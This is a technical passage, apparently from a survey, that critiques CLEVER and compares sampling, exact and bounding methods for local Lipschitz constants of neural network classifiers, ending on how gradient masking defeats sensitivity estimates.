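Even when every condition holds, the end-point may be too far from the sampled slopes to estimate. Suppose the slope of the margin function is steepest at the image itself, where it equals 10, and drops in proportion to the squared distance from the image, reaching 2 at the edge of the ball. By the volume formula for a ball, the slope exceeds $10 - s$ in a share $(s/8)^{d/2}$ of the ball. This share is a power of $s$, so the limit is reverse Weibull, with $c = d/2$ and the end-point at $L = 10$. For CIFAR images, $c$ is 1,536.

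The gap between the sampled maximum and $L$ shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/d}$. *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin* (2026) derives the same rate for estimating a function's minimum by the best of $n$ random trials, and calls it a curse of dimensionality. Halving the gap would take about $10^{462}$ times as many samples. The maximum slope is 2.04 in a typical batch of 1,024 samples and about 2.07 across all 512,000.

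Everything thus depends on the extrapolation. The batch maxima have a standard deviation of about 0.007, so the end-point lies some 1,200 standard deviations above them. To see what a fit can make of this, set $a = \mu + c\sigma$ and $b = c\sigma$. The reverse Weibull function becomes

$$G(y) = \exp\Big\{-\Big(1 - \frac{y-\mu}{c\,\sigma}\Big)^{c}\Big\},$$

which approaches the Gumbel function with location $\mu$ and scale $\sigma$ as $c$ grows. The curve hardly changes any more once $c$ is large, but its end-point $\mu + c\sigma$ keeps moving away. In the example, $\mu$ is 2.036 and $\sigma$ about 0.0052. Replacing the true shape of 1,536 by 50 changes the distribution function by less than 0.005 at every point, but it moves the end-point from 10 to 2.3.

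With only 500 batch maxima, chance variation is much larger than this difference, so the data can't distinguish a steepest slope of 2.3 from one of 10. If the fit gives 2.3, the score is more than four times what the true $L$ would give. The fit could also give a much larger $c$, with an end-point far above 10 and a needlessly small score. Dependence on fewer directions wouldn't help much. If the slope rose steadily along one direction and didn't depend on the others, $c$ would be $(d+1)/2$, which is almost the same.

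Real margin functions are more complicated than this, and the shape can differ from $d/2$ where many parts of the ball are almost equally steep. Still, work on global optimisation gives little reason to expect better results. *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence* (2022) shows that random search converges much more slowly on the problems it studies than the classical estimates predict, because those estimates rely on asymptotic properties that samples of a practical size don't have. CLEVER relies on the same kind of approximation when it applies a limit theorem to batches of 1,024.

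Extrapolation can't help if the sample misses the steep region, as in the CIFAR version of the one-dimensional example. The 500 batch maxima would all be 0.2 and could not be used to infer the slope of 10.2. *Why does Monte Carlo fail to work properly in high-dimensional optimization problems?* (2016) makes the same point about random search for a function's minimum, which fails even if only the minimum value is needed and not its location.

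### Maximum likelihood at an end-point

Maximum likelihood normally guarantees that, with enough data, the estimate approaches the true value and its errors follow a normal distribution. The usual proofs assume that the range of possible observations doesn't depend on the parameters. Here it does, because changing $a$ changes which values are possible. Zhang and Shaby (2020), in *Uniqueness and global optimality of the maximum likelihood estimator*, note that the standard conditions therefore fail for the generalised extreme value distribution, a formula that combines all three families. At the time, statisticians had only recently proved both guarantees for this distribution, for estimates found locally within a restricted set of parameters.

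How serious the problem is depends on the shape. *Indirect Statistical Inference with Guaranteed Necessity and Sufficiency* (2025) summarises results that the statistician Richard Smith published in 1985, in terms of a parameter $\xi$ that equals $-1/c$ for the reverse Weibull family:

| Shape in CLEVER's notation | Behaviour of maximum likelihood |
|---|---|
| $c > 2$ | The usual guarantees hold |
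| $1 < c < 2$ | An estimate generally exists, but its errors don't follow the usual pattern |
| $c < 1$ | An estimate is unlikely to exist |

The density of the reverse Weibull distribution contains the factor $(a-y)^{c-1}$. If $c$ is below 1, this factor grows without limit as $y$ approaches $a$. The likelihood therefore has no upper bound as $a$ moves down towards the largest batch maximum. An optimiser would stop with $a$ somewhere near the largest sampled value, and CLEVER would do no better than the plain sampled maximum.

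When $c$ is small, slopes close to $L$ are common in the ball and the plain maximum is already a good estimate, so this irregularity is probably less harmful in practice than a large $c$. When $c$ is large, the usual guarantees hold in theory, but the likelihood is so flat that 500 maxima contain almost no information about the end-point.

### Goodness-of-fit tests

Weng and colleagues checked their fits with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic is the largest vertical distance between the fitted distribution function and the share of batch maxima at or below each value. A $p$-value below 0.05 means that a distance at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the data came from the fitted distribution. They report that $p$ was above 0.05 for all or nearly all images in most combinations of network, target and norm, and they take this as validating the reverse Weibull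 distribution and the end-point estimate.

Failing to reject a distribution doesn't confirm that it is correct. With 500 batch maxima, the test rejects only if the distance exceeds about 0.06. In the example with a slope of 10 at the image, the curve with the wrong end-point differs from the true one by less than 0.005, so the test has practically no chance of detecting the error. It wouldn't detect the Gumbel case above either. The test measures the largest discrepancy anywhere in the distribution, which is usually in the middle, but CLEVER depends on the curve being right beyond the largest observation.

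The pass rates are too high to be explained by good fits alone. Even if every fit were correct and the $p$-values were valid, about 5% of the tests should reject by chance. For the MNIST network with one hidden layer, this would be around 25 of 500 images, and the probability of seeing none is less than one in a hundred billion. Yet the reported pass rate is 100% for every target and both norms. This is probably because the ordinary test assumes a distribution chosen in advance, while here the three parameters were fitted to the same 500 maxima used in the test. Fitting moves the curve closer to the data, which reduces the distance and raises the $p$-value.

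The pass rate was lowest, at 93.3%, for the MNIST network with bounded ReLU and the least likely class. The average score also exceeded the attack's perturbation by the largest amount in this case. The test may therefore catch some bad fits, but the CIFAR network with one hidden layer had a pass rate of 100% even though its average score for the runner-up class was more than twice the perturbation.

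### The fit as a heuristic

CLEVER still has some value despite these objections. Extrapolation moves the estimate of $L$ in the right direction, since the sampled maximum can't exceed $L$. A three-parameter curve may describe batch maxima well even if no theorem justifies it, as such curves do in many other fields. In most of the comparisons, the average score was below the attack's perturbation and within an order of magnitude of it, which would be hard to achieve with a global Lipschitz constant on an ImageNet network.

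If the reverse Weibull fit is a heuristic, the case for it has to come from experiments. Weng and colleagues compare CLEVER with the pair-slope method, which also uses an extreme-value fit, but they give no scores based on the plain maximum of the same gradients. Their results therefore support sampling gradients instead of pair slopes, but don't show how much the fit adds.

### A second-order version

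The original score uses the steepest slope in the ball as if it applied all the way from the image to the class boundary. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, derived a bound that starts from the slope at the image and allows it to grow. The growth rate comes from the Hessian, the matrix $H$ of second derivatives of the margin function. For a twice-differentiable $g$, there is a point on the line from $x_0$ to $x_0 + \delta$, at some fraction $s$ of the way, such that

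$$g(x_0+\delta) = g(x_0) + \langle\nabla g(x_0), \delta\rangle + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H(x_0+s\delta)\,\delta .$$

Let $h = \|\nabla g(x_0)\|_q$ be the slope at the image, and let $M$ be the largest value in the ball of the Hessian's induced norm, which is the largest $q$-norm of $Hv$ over all $v$ with $p$-norm 1. Hölder's inequality limits the linear term to $h\|\delta\|_p$ and the quadratic term to $\tfrac12 M\|\delta\|_p^2$, so

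$$g(x_0+\delta) \ge g(x_0) - h\,\|\delta\|_p - \tfrac12 M\,\|\delta\|_p^2 .$$

The right-hand side stays non-negative up to the positive root of the quadratic equation, which gives the bound

$$\min\Big\{\frac{-h + \sqrt{h^2 + 2M g(x_0)}}{M},\; R\Big\}.$$

The printed theorem defines $h$ with the $p$-norm of the gradient, but the proof uses the $q$-norm, and only the $q$-norm gives a valid bound. The two norms are the same when $p = 2$. For $\infty$-norm perturbations, the printed version would use the largest absolute value among the derivatives instead of the sum of their absolute values. If all 784 derivatives for an MNIST image were equal, $h$ would be 784 times too small.

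A simple example shows how much the second-order term can improve the bound. Let $g(t) = 1 - t - t^2$ with $x_0 = 0$, so that $g$ reaches zero at $t = 0.618$. Here $h = 1$ and $M = 2$, and the second-order bound is $(-1+\sqrt5)/2$, which is exactly the distance to that zero. The steepest slope in a ball of radius $R$ is $1 + 2R$, so the first-order bound reaches its maximum of 0.5 at $R = 0.5$ and falls to 0.09 at $R = 5$.

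The second-order score estimates $M$ the way CLEVER estimates $L$, by sampling Hessian norms in the ball and fitting a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima. For the 2-norm, the Hessian norm is a spectral norm, and Weng and colleagues compute it by power iteration at each sampled point, which may add to the underestimation. The method also needs smooth activation functions. In a ReLU network, the Hessian is zero wherever it exists, so the estimate of $M$ would be 0 and the formula would reduce to the first-order distance estimate, which carries no guarantee.

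They compared the two scores on a seven-layer CIFAR network with tanh units and a validation accuracy of 72.6%, using 100 batches of 200 samples for each.

| Target class | First-order score | Second-order score | Images with a larger second-order score | Perturbation found by Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46% | 0.310 |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24% | 0.264 |
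| Runner-up | about 0.025 | about 0.025 | 82% | 0.101 |

The attack's perturbations are four to seven times as large as the average scores. Neither score is consistently larger than the other. For the runner-up, the second-order score was larger on 82% of the images, by 58% on average. Weng and colleagues suggest that the second-order approximation is probably more accurate for images where it gives the larger score.

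This would follow if both scores were true lower bounds, because the larger of two lower bounds is closer to the true value. But the scores are estimates, and one may also be larger because the sample missed the steepest slope or the strongest curvature, so taking the larger score for each image would tend to select these errors. The objections to the extreme-value fit apply to $M$ as much as to $L$.

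### How software and reviews describe CLEVER

CLEVER is available in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library developed by IBM researchers for testing and defending classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes two functions, `clever_t` for a chosen target class and `clever_u` for any change of class. The algorithm follows the original and caps the score at $R$, unlike the script that Weng and Zhang released.

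Nicolae and colleagues first describe the score as an estimate of a lower bound, but then treat the estimate as the bound itself. They write that a perturbation smaller than the score "implies" that the class stays the same. That is true of the capped bound with the true $L$, but not always of the estimate that the function returns. A user who read only the documentation would have no reason to expect the difference.

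The same library includes loss sensitivity, a metric that takes less computation and averages the gradient norm of the loss over the test points. Nicolae and colleagues describe it as an estimate of the model's Lipschitz constant, although an average over single points can be far below the maximum over a region.

A recent review by Luo and colleagues presents CLEVER's statistical argument without the objections. They define a variable as the limit of the sampled maximum as the number of samples goes to infinity, and state that its distribution must belong to one of the three families. But without rescaling, this limit is a constant, and the theorem applies only to the rescaled maximum. They also describe the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant as an upper bound on the adversarial perturbation, when it is a lower bound. In a later comparison of estimation methods, they say CLEVER scales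 well and often gives tight empirical estimates, but add that methods of this kind "do not provide formal certificates".

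## Checking the estimates against directed search and exact computation

For small ReLU networks, one can compute the local Lipschitz constant $L$ exactly and see how far the sampled estimates fall below it. For larger networks the exact computation takes too long, but one can still bound $L$ between the steepest slope found by search and a computed, proven upper bound.

### What each kind of method guarantees

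A sampled maximum never exceeds $L$, and neither does the steepest slope found by directed search, which uses gradients to decide where to look next. An exact method returns $L$ itself, and a bounding method returns a number that is provably at least $L$. Dividing the margin by these numbers reverses their order:

$$\frac{g(x_0)}{\text{proved upper bound}} \;\le\; \frac{g(x_0)}{L} \;\le\; \frac{g(x_0)}{\text{steepest slope found}} .$$

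With the cap at $R$, the two quotients on the left are certified lower bounds on $\Delta_{\min}$. The quotient on the right may not be one, and it grows as the search gets less thorough. The method with the weakest guarantee therefore makes the classifier look the most robust. (CLEVER has no fixed place in this order, because its fitted end-point can land on either side of $L$.)

The one-dimensional example, $g(t) = 1 - 0.2t - 10\max(0,\,t-0.8)$ with $x_0 = 0$ and $R = 1$, shows the reversal. Its minimum adversarial perturbation is 0.882.

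| Method | Relation to $L$ | Value | Margin ÷ value, capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled gradients, all from the left of 0.8 | at most $L$ | 0.2 | 1 (false) |
| Directed search, started at 0.9 | at most $L$ | 2.2 | 0.455 |
| Exact calculation | equal to $L$ | 10.2 | 0.098 |
| A loose upper bound, say | at least $L$ | 20 | 0.05 |

### Climbing to a steep slope

In a ReLU network, a search can't simply climb the gradient norm. The norm is constant within each linear region, so its own derivative is zero and gives no direction to move in. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, instead look for the nearby point with the largest output change per unit of input change. For a margin function, this means maximising

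$$r(x) = \frac{|g(x) - g(x_0)|}{\|x - x_0\|_p}$$

over the ball around $x_0$. The search starts at some other point in the ball, since the ratio is undefined at $x_0$, takes a step along the gradient of $r$, moves back into the ball if the step has left it, and repeats.

For the 2-norm, let $\rho$ be the distance from $x_0$ to $x$, let $u$ be the direction from $x_0$ to $x$, and let $s$ be the sign of $g(x) - g(x_0)$. Differentiating the ratio gives

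$$\nabla r(x) = \frac{s\,\nabla g(x) - r(x)\,u}{\rho} .$$

If $g$ is linear, the numerator is, up to sign, the component of the gradient of $g$ perpendicular to $u$. Each step therefore turns the line from $x_0$ to $x$ towards the steepest direction, until the ratio equals the full slope. This removes the main defect of random pairs, whose slopes are typically too small by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$.

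Directed search can do much better than uniform sampling. In the CIFAR version of the one-dimensional example, uniform sampling almost certainly misses the steep part, which lies beyond $t = 0.8$ along one direction. A directed search that starts at a random point near the edge of the ball, at distance 5, turns towards that direction. As it does, $t$ passes 0.8 and the ratio climbs to 8.6 at $t = 5$. The quotient is then 0.116, below the true distance of 0.882.

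But a search that starts 0.5 from the image and takes small steps ends at a ratio of 0.2. Once the search points in the right direction, the gradient of the ratio is zero, so the search stops 0.3 short of where the steep part begins. The quotient is then 5, as with random sampling. The result depends on the starting point, step size and number of steps.

A gradient-based attack uses a similar procedure and has the same weaknesses. If the search visits an adversarial example $x'$, where $g(x') < 0$, the margin has changed by more than $g(x_0)$. Then $r(x')$ is greater than $g(x_0)/\|x'-x_0\|_p$, so the quotient is smaller than $\|x'-x_0\|_p$. Conversely, if the quotient exceeds $\Delta_{\min}$, the search has not found a ratio as high as the one at the nearest adversarial example. A misleadingly large quotient thus comes from the same kind of failure as an unsuccessful attack. Flat areas,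 local maxima and gradients that point the wrong way can all cause it.

The margin-over-Lipschitz proof uses only pairs that include $x_0$, so the true maximum of the ratio $r$ over the ball could replace $L$. In the table above, this maximum is 2.2, which gives a bound of 0.455, much better than 0.098. Certifying that bound would require proving that no point in the ball has a higher ratio, which a search doesn't do.

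### Sampling more densely where slopes vary

Adaptive sampling also tries to spend its effort in promising places, but it doesn't climb. The method in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* divides the region into boxes and gives each box $B$ the score

$$m_B + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(t+1)}{n_B}}\;\sigma_B ,$$

where $m_B$ is the steepest slope found in the box so far, $n_B$ the number of samples taken there, $\sigma_B$ a measure of how much those slopes vary, and $t$ the number of samples taken overall. The next sample comes from the box with the highest score. The second term favours boxes with few samples or very uneven slopes, and the constant $c$ sets its weight. From time to time the program splits the highest-scoring box in half across its longest side.

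On small synthetic problems, this gave better estimates than uniform sampling with the same number of gradients (60,000). Cutting the region into 128 equal boxes and sampling each equally made almost no difference, so the benefit comes from choosing between the boxes.

The benefit of adaptive sampling mostly disappears on images. The networks were trained to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart in MNIST. With one or two hidden layers of 8 units, uniform and adaptive sampling gave the same result to at least four digits, within 0.3% of the exact value. With two hidden layers of 20 units and 150,000 gradients, the uniform estimate was 20.7% too low and the adaptive estimate was 17.0% too low. The adaptive run took 45 seconds, while the exact calculation took 6 seconds.

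A likely reason is that a box in 784 dimensions has too many sides to split. In the synthetic tests, the program split a box after 2, 4, 8 samples and so on. On this schedule, 150,000 samples allow 17 splits, so even the smallest box would keep its full length along at least 767 of its 784 sides. Sampling within such a box is hardly different from sampling the whole region.

The experimenters describe scale as a key limitation and say their method is still far from handling networks the size of foundation models. In one test on untrained networks with a 60-second limit, adaptive sampling finished on 11 hidden layers of 64 units each, while the exact method finished on only three. But a sampling method can easily finish within a time limit, because it can stop after any number of samples. Beyond three layers, this test had no exact values to check the sampling estimates against.

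### Turning backpropagation into an optimisation problem

Jordan and Dimakis compute the exact value with a method called LipMIP. It relies on the fact that only finitely many gradients are possible in a ReLU network. If $\Lambda_i$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit in layer $i$ and a 0 for each inactive one, backpropagation multiplies

$$\nabla g(x) = W_1^\top \Lambda_1 W_2^\top \Lambda_2 \cdots W_m^\top \Lambda_m\, v ,$$

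where the $W_i$ are the weight matrices of the $m$ hidden layers and $v$ holds the output weights. Only the zeros and ones depend on the input. Finding the steepest slope therefore means finding the best pattern of zeros and ones among those that some input in the region actually produces.

A mixed-integer program can express this. Such a program maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The construction goes as follows:

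1. For each hidden unit, compute numbers $l$ and $u$ such that its input $z$ stays between them throughout the region.
2. If $l < 0 < u$, give the unit a variable $a$ that can only be 0 or 1, and require $l(1-a) \le z \le ua$. This forces $a = 1$ where $z$ is positive and $a = 0$ where $z$ is negative. (The constraints printed in the appendix mix up the two bounds.)
3. Wherever the forward or backward pass multiplies a quantity $s$ by $a$, replace the product with a new variable $y$. If $s$ lies between $s^-\le 0$ and $s^+\ge 0$, require $s^-a \le y \le s^+a$ and $s - s^+(1-a) \le y \le s - s^-(1-a)$. The first pair forces $y = 0$ when $a = 0$, and the second forces $y = s$ when $a = 1$.
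4. Express the dual norm of the gradient in the same way and maximise it.

The last step works for perturbations in the $\infty$-norm and the 1-norm, because their dual norms involve only absolute values, sums and maxima. The method also requires the network to be in general position, which rules out false slopes at kinks.

A solver first lets the 0–1 variables take fractional values. This makes the problem easy and can't lower the maximum, so the result is an upper bound. The solver then fixes the variables one by one, discarding combinations that can't beat the best complete pattern found so far, until the upper bound equals that pattern's value.

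A small network shows what each stage contributes. Let

$$g(t) = \max(0,\,t-0.1) - \max(0,\,-t-0.1) \quad \text{for } -1 \le t \le 1 .$$

The slope is $a_1 + a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ record whether each unit is active. Bounding the two units separately gives an upper bound of 2, because each unit could be active. But the first is active only when $t > 0.1$ and the second only when $t < -0.1$, so they are never active together and the steepest slope is 1. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ can be fractions, the inequalities in step 2 give $a_1 + a_2 \le 2 - 0.2/1.1$, or about 1.82. The solver returns 1 only when $a_1$ and $a_2$ must be whole numbers.

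### How far the estimates were from the exact value

Jordan and Dimakis used the exact values to measure the errors of other methods. They trained 20 networks to distinguish MNIST ones from sevens, each with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units. For each network, they computed the constants for $\infty$-norm perturbations in 20 balls of radius 0.1. They also trained a second group of networks on synthetic data, with ten inputs and three hidden layers of 20 or 30 units, and computed the constants for these over the whole unit cube.

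The table gives the average errors. Its middle column gives the margin-over-Lipschitz quotient that results from an error of that size on MNIST, scaled so that the quotient with the exact constant is 1.

| Method | Error on MNIST | Effect on the quotient | Error on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 random gradients | −42% | 1.72 | −33% |
| CLEVER | −37% | 1.59 | +28% |
| Exact calculation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
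| LipMIP with fractional variables | +39% | 0.72 | +362% |
| FastLip (interval arithmetic) | +63% | 0.61 | +388% |
| LipSDP (semidefinite programming) | +114% | 0.47 | +39% |
| SeqLip (a layer-by-layer heuristic) | +120% | 0.46 | +99% |
| Product of the layers' norms | +213% | 0.32 | +997% |

On MNIST, CLEVER used 512,000 gradients and an extreme-value fit, but its error was only five percentage points smaller than the error from 1,000 random gradients. This is direct evidence that neither many more samples nor the fit removes the error in 784 dimensions, although the comparison can't separate their effects. The quotient was still about 1.6 times too large, but this alone doesn't mean it exceeded $\Delta_{\min}$.

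On the synthetic networks, CLEVER overestimated the constant $L$ by 28% on average. Sampled gradient norms can't exceed $L$, so the fit must have caused the error. A user who sees only the score cannot tell whether CLEVER overestimated or underestimated $L$.

The results were similar for 1-norm perturbations on MNIST. In balls of radius 0.1, random gradients were 44% too low and CLEVER 38% too low. On small untrained networks with 16 inputs, the errors were 30% and 13%. (For the synthetic networks, the printed table gives CLEVER an error of zero and the exact method an error of 4.18%. The two rows have probably changed places, which would make CLEVER's error +4.18%.)

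LipSDP and SeqLip have errors of more than 16,000% in the 1-norm experiment, mostly because the experiment multiplied their 2-norm results by $\sqrt{784} = 28$ to convert them. This conversion is unnecessary, because the relevant dual norm for the 1-norm is the largest absolute partial derivative, which never exceeds the 2-norm of the gradient. Without it, the error of LipSDP would be about 480%. Both methods also give global constants, which puts them at a disadvantage in a small ball.

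The errors may not carry over exactly to real photographs or digits. The balls had random centres, which in the 1-norm experiment were random points in the cube of possible images and look like noise. Novak and colleagues found that networks behave differently near training images than elsewhere. The networks also had only 60 hidden units, because even at that size the exact method took an average of 69 seconds per ball. CLEVER took 21 seconds, 1,000 random gradients took a third of a second, and FastLip took two thousandths of a second.

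Exact values also allow comparisons of training methods that are free of estimation error. On networks with two inputs, Jordan and Dimakis found that both the constant and the absolute errors of the estimates rose during training. Penalising the squared weights, a standard way to keep a network simple, surprisingly gave a larger constant than no penalty. Training on images perturbed with FGSM kept the constant lowest. In further tests, the constant grew much faster with depth than with width.

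With many classes, one has to run the program separately for each rival class or find a shortcut. Jordan and Dimakis tested a combined program on networks with 100 classes and three hidden layers of 40 units. It took 6 seconds instead of 98, but the average constant rose from 72 to 350. Their formula for the separate runs takes the smallest of the rivals' constants, while a single constant for all rivals must be at least as large as the largest. Some of the increase may therefore come from differences between the rivals rather than a loose bound.

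### The hardness theorem

Jordan and Dimakis proved that no method can be both fast and reliable in general if the exponential time hypothesis is true. The hypothesis concerns 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain form can be satisfied. It states that no algorithm solves every case of 3SAT in less than exponential time. Most complexity theorists consider it plausible, but nobody has proved it.

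Under this assumption, for any $c > 0$, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of every ReLU network to within a factor of order $n^{1-c}$, where $n$ is the size of the network's description. The theorem covers the 1-norm and the $\infty$-norm. For the 2-norm, Jordan and Dimakis cite an earlier proof that exact computation is NP-hard. That proof leaves open whether a good approximation is possible in polynomial time.

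The proof turns a graph problem into a network. An independent set in a graph is a set of vertices, no two of which share an edge, and even approximating the size of the largest one is extremely hard. The network has one input and one hidden unit per vertex, and its first layer clips each input to the range from $-1$ to 1. A vertex's hidden unit is active only if that vertex's input is very close to 1 and the inputs of all its neighbours are very close to $-1$. Two neighbours can't be active together, so the active units always form an independent set. The output weights let each active unit add at most 1 to the 1-norm of the gradient, and at some input every unit in a largest independent set adds exactly 1. The steepest slope therefore equals the size of the largest independent set.

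Random sampling also works badly on this network. For a graph with 100 vertices, each with three neighbours, "very close" in the proof means within 1/102. If a point is sampled uniformly from the cube between $-1$ and 1, each input is therefore in the right range with a probability of at most 1/204. Activating a particular unit requires four inputs in the right range, which has a probability of about 6 in $10^{10}$ or less. Even with 512,000 samples, the chance of activating any unit is below 3%. If no unit is activated, every sampled gradient is zero, although the true constant is at least 25, because such a graph always has an independent set of 25 vertices. Directed search from these points does no better, because the function is flat there.

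The theorem is a worst-case result, which means that for every fast method with a claimed accuracy, there are networks on which the claim fails. It doesn't imply that sampling works badly on a trained classifier, and nobody trains networks like the one in the proof. The proof also builds its networks for the entire input space rather than a small ball around an image, although all the slopes in the construction lie inside the cube.

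The theorem covers deterministic algorithms, so it doesn't apply directly to random sampling. But a sampling method that approximated the constant of every network with high probability would also approximate the largest independent set with high probability, and complexity theorists don't expect that to be possible either. The theorem also applies to fast upper bounds such as FastLip's, which are valid for every network and so must be extremely loose for some.

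### Splitting the region into linear pieces

LipMIP uses a general-purpose solver to search over activation patterns. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) uses a search written specifically for ReLU networks, and it works for any $p$-norm. The search uses branch and bound, which repeatedly splits a problem into smaller ones and discards those that can't contain the answer.

The program first determines which units are always active or always inactive in the region, and marks the others as undecided. To bound the slope, it multiplies the weight matrices as in backpropagation, but uses the interval from 0 to 1 for each undecided unit, which produces an interval for every derivative. The norm of the largest absolute values in these intervals is an upper bound on $L$.

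The program then picks the part of the region with the highest upper bound and splits it along the surface where one undecided unit switches on. In the two-unit example above, the first bound is 2. Splitting at $t = 0.1$ gives a right-hand part where only the first unit is active, so the slope is exactly 1. In the left-hand part, the first unit is inactive and the second is undecided, so the slope is at most 1. The highest upper bound is now 1, and the right-hand part attains it, so the program stops without splitting the left-hand part.

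Once a part has no undecided units, its Jacobian is a fixed matrix, so the program can compute whichever norm the user wants, not just the 1-norm or the $\infty$-norm. If the region contains $P$ linear pieces, the program creates at most $2P-1$ subproblems, and usually far fewer. But $P$ can grow exponentially with the number of units.

Bhowmick and colleagues report how the 2-norm bounds improve with time. The last three networks have ten inputs and cover the cube with side 0.1.

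| Hidden layers | First upper bound | Exact constant | Time to exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 (Iris flower data) | 8.8 | 6.8 | 0.09 s |
| 15, 10 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 0.28 s |
| 20, 15, 10 | 101.9 | 40.1 | 3.4 s |
| 30, 30, 30 | 139.8 | 19.5 | 79 s |

The first bound for the largest network was seven times too high, and the program took 19 seconds to reach a bound of 30.7. A user can stop the program at any point and still have a valid upper bound. Its one numerical weakness is the limited precision of the solver that checks whether a part of the region exists. In rare cases the solver may accept an impossible pattern of active units, which can make the reported constant too large but not too small.

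### Upper bounds for convolutional networks

Networks with more than a few dozen units are too large for exact computation. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tightens the upper bound by replacing intervals with linear functions.

Consider a derivative $D$ that backpropagation has carried back to an undecided unit, and suppose that $D$ is known to lie between $-1.5$ and 1.5. The unit multiplies $D$ by a number between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic concludes only that the product also lies between $-1.5$ and 1.5, whatever the value of $D$. But the product always lies between $\min(D,0)$ and $\max(D,0)$, and straight lines can enclose this range more tightly:

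$$0.5D - 0.75 \;\le\; \text{product} \;\le\; 0.5D + 0.75 .$$

The lines are 1.5 apart, half the width of the interval. They also show how the product depends on $D$. When several derivatives depend on the same later layer, their errors can partly cancel, but interval arithmetic treats each as if it could take its worst value independently.

The method substitutes such inequalities layer by layer until a single linear bound on the norm of the whole Jacobian remains. Shi and colleagues proved that no other pair of lines is tighter for this step, and that an earlier method, RecurJac, is the special case that uses intervals. If there is time, the method also splits undecided units into active and inactive cases, as LipBaB does, starting with the units that seem likely to improve the bound most.

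On a small fully connected network with 16 inputs and 32 units per hidden layer, the new bound was 12.28 before any splitting, and the exact constant was 12.13. With 128 units per layer, the exact methods did not finish in time. When LipMIP was stopped after 1,000 seconds, its upper bound was 457, which is valid but about nine times the 49 obtained by multiplying the layers' norms. The new method reached 36 in seven seconds and 29 after a minute of splitting.

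The largest networks in these experiments were six-layer convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives the average upper bounds over 100 test images. They apply to $\infty$-norm perturbations and to the largest change in any single logit.

| Network | Product of norms | Interval bounds (RecurJac) | Linear bounds | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
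| MNIST, 4 layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

The linear bounds are much lower than the interval bounds, especially for the deeper networks, where they are 12 and 28 times lower. But a certificate based on the linear bounds would often be useless. If the six-layer CIFAR-10 network has a margin of 10 at some image, the certified distance is $10/(2 \times 1{,}049{,}448)$, or about 5 millionths, because the difference between two logits can change twice as fast as either one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store is 1/255, which is roughly 800 times larger than the certified distance.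 The same margin on the four-layer CIFAR-10 network would give a certified distance of about a fifteenth of that smallest change.

These figures could mean that the networks are this steep somewhere in the ball, or that the bounds are still far too high. Comparing upper bounds can't show which is true. Because the linear bounds are 28 times lower than the interval bounds on average, we know the interval bounds were at least 28 times too high on average, but we don't know how much too high the linear bounds might be.

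A sampled maximum can help here because it gives a lower bound on $L$. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* includes two MNIST networks for which LipMIP ran out of time. For one with three hidden layers of 8 units, the steepest sampled slope was 89.9 and the interrupted LipMIP run gave an upper bound of 114.5, about 27% higher. For one with five such layers, the sampled slope was 94.1 and the best upper bound, from LipSDP, was 429.1. These bounds differ by a factor of 4.6, although the network has only 40 hidden units.

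The experimenters attribute this gap to the upper bound, which they call very loose. Their results on a smaller network suggest that sampling error also contributes. That network has two hidden layers of 20 units and an exact Lipschitz constant of 349.7. LipSDP's bound was 37% too high, and the estimate from uniform sampling was 21% too low. Without an exact value, a large gap could come mainly from a loose bound or from a steep region that the samples missed.

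## How gradient masking deceives local sensitivity estimates

A random sample may miss a steep region because the region is small. Gradient masking can make sampling fail even when the output changes quickly throughout the ball, because some component of the network keeps the gradients from reflecting those changes. As Goodfellow defines it, a masked gradient may be too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction. The adversarial perturbations still exist, but gradient-based methods no longer find them.

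Some networks learn to mask their gradients during training without anyone intending it. In others, masking results from a component the designers built in, such as a step that compresses each image before classifying it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reserves the term "obfuscated gradients" for the built-in kind. It examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, all said to withstand attackers with full access to the network, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

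### Flat steps, saturation and distorted surfaces

Rounding the pixel values turns a margin function into a step function. Its gradient is zero on each step, however much the output changes from one step to the next. PyTorch returns a zero derivative for rounding and raises no error.

Numerical saturation can also produce zero gradients. The softmax function can give a class a probability so close to 1 that the computer stores exactly 1. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found this in classifiers, all undefended against attacks, that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. For a ResNet-20 trained on clearly marked and clearly empty bubbles, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss was exactly zero at all 1,000 test images, compared with none for a linear classifier.

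The zeros come from rounding, as two similar-looking filled-in marks show. For one mark, the network's two logits were 49.2 and $-48.6$. The probability of the wrong class should have been $e^{-97.8}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, but 32-bit arithmetic rounded it to 0. This made the difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label exactly zero, and the loss gradient, which has that difference as a factor, was zero too. For the other mark, the logits were 18.5 and $-18.1$. The probability of the wrong class was $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$, which is large enough to store, so the gradient wasn't zero.

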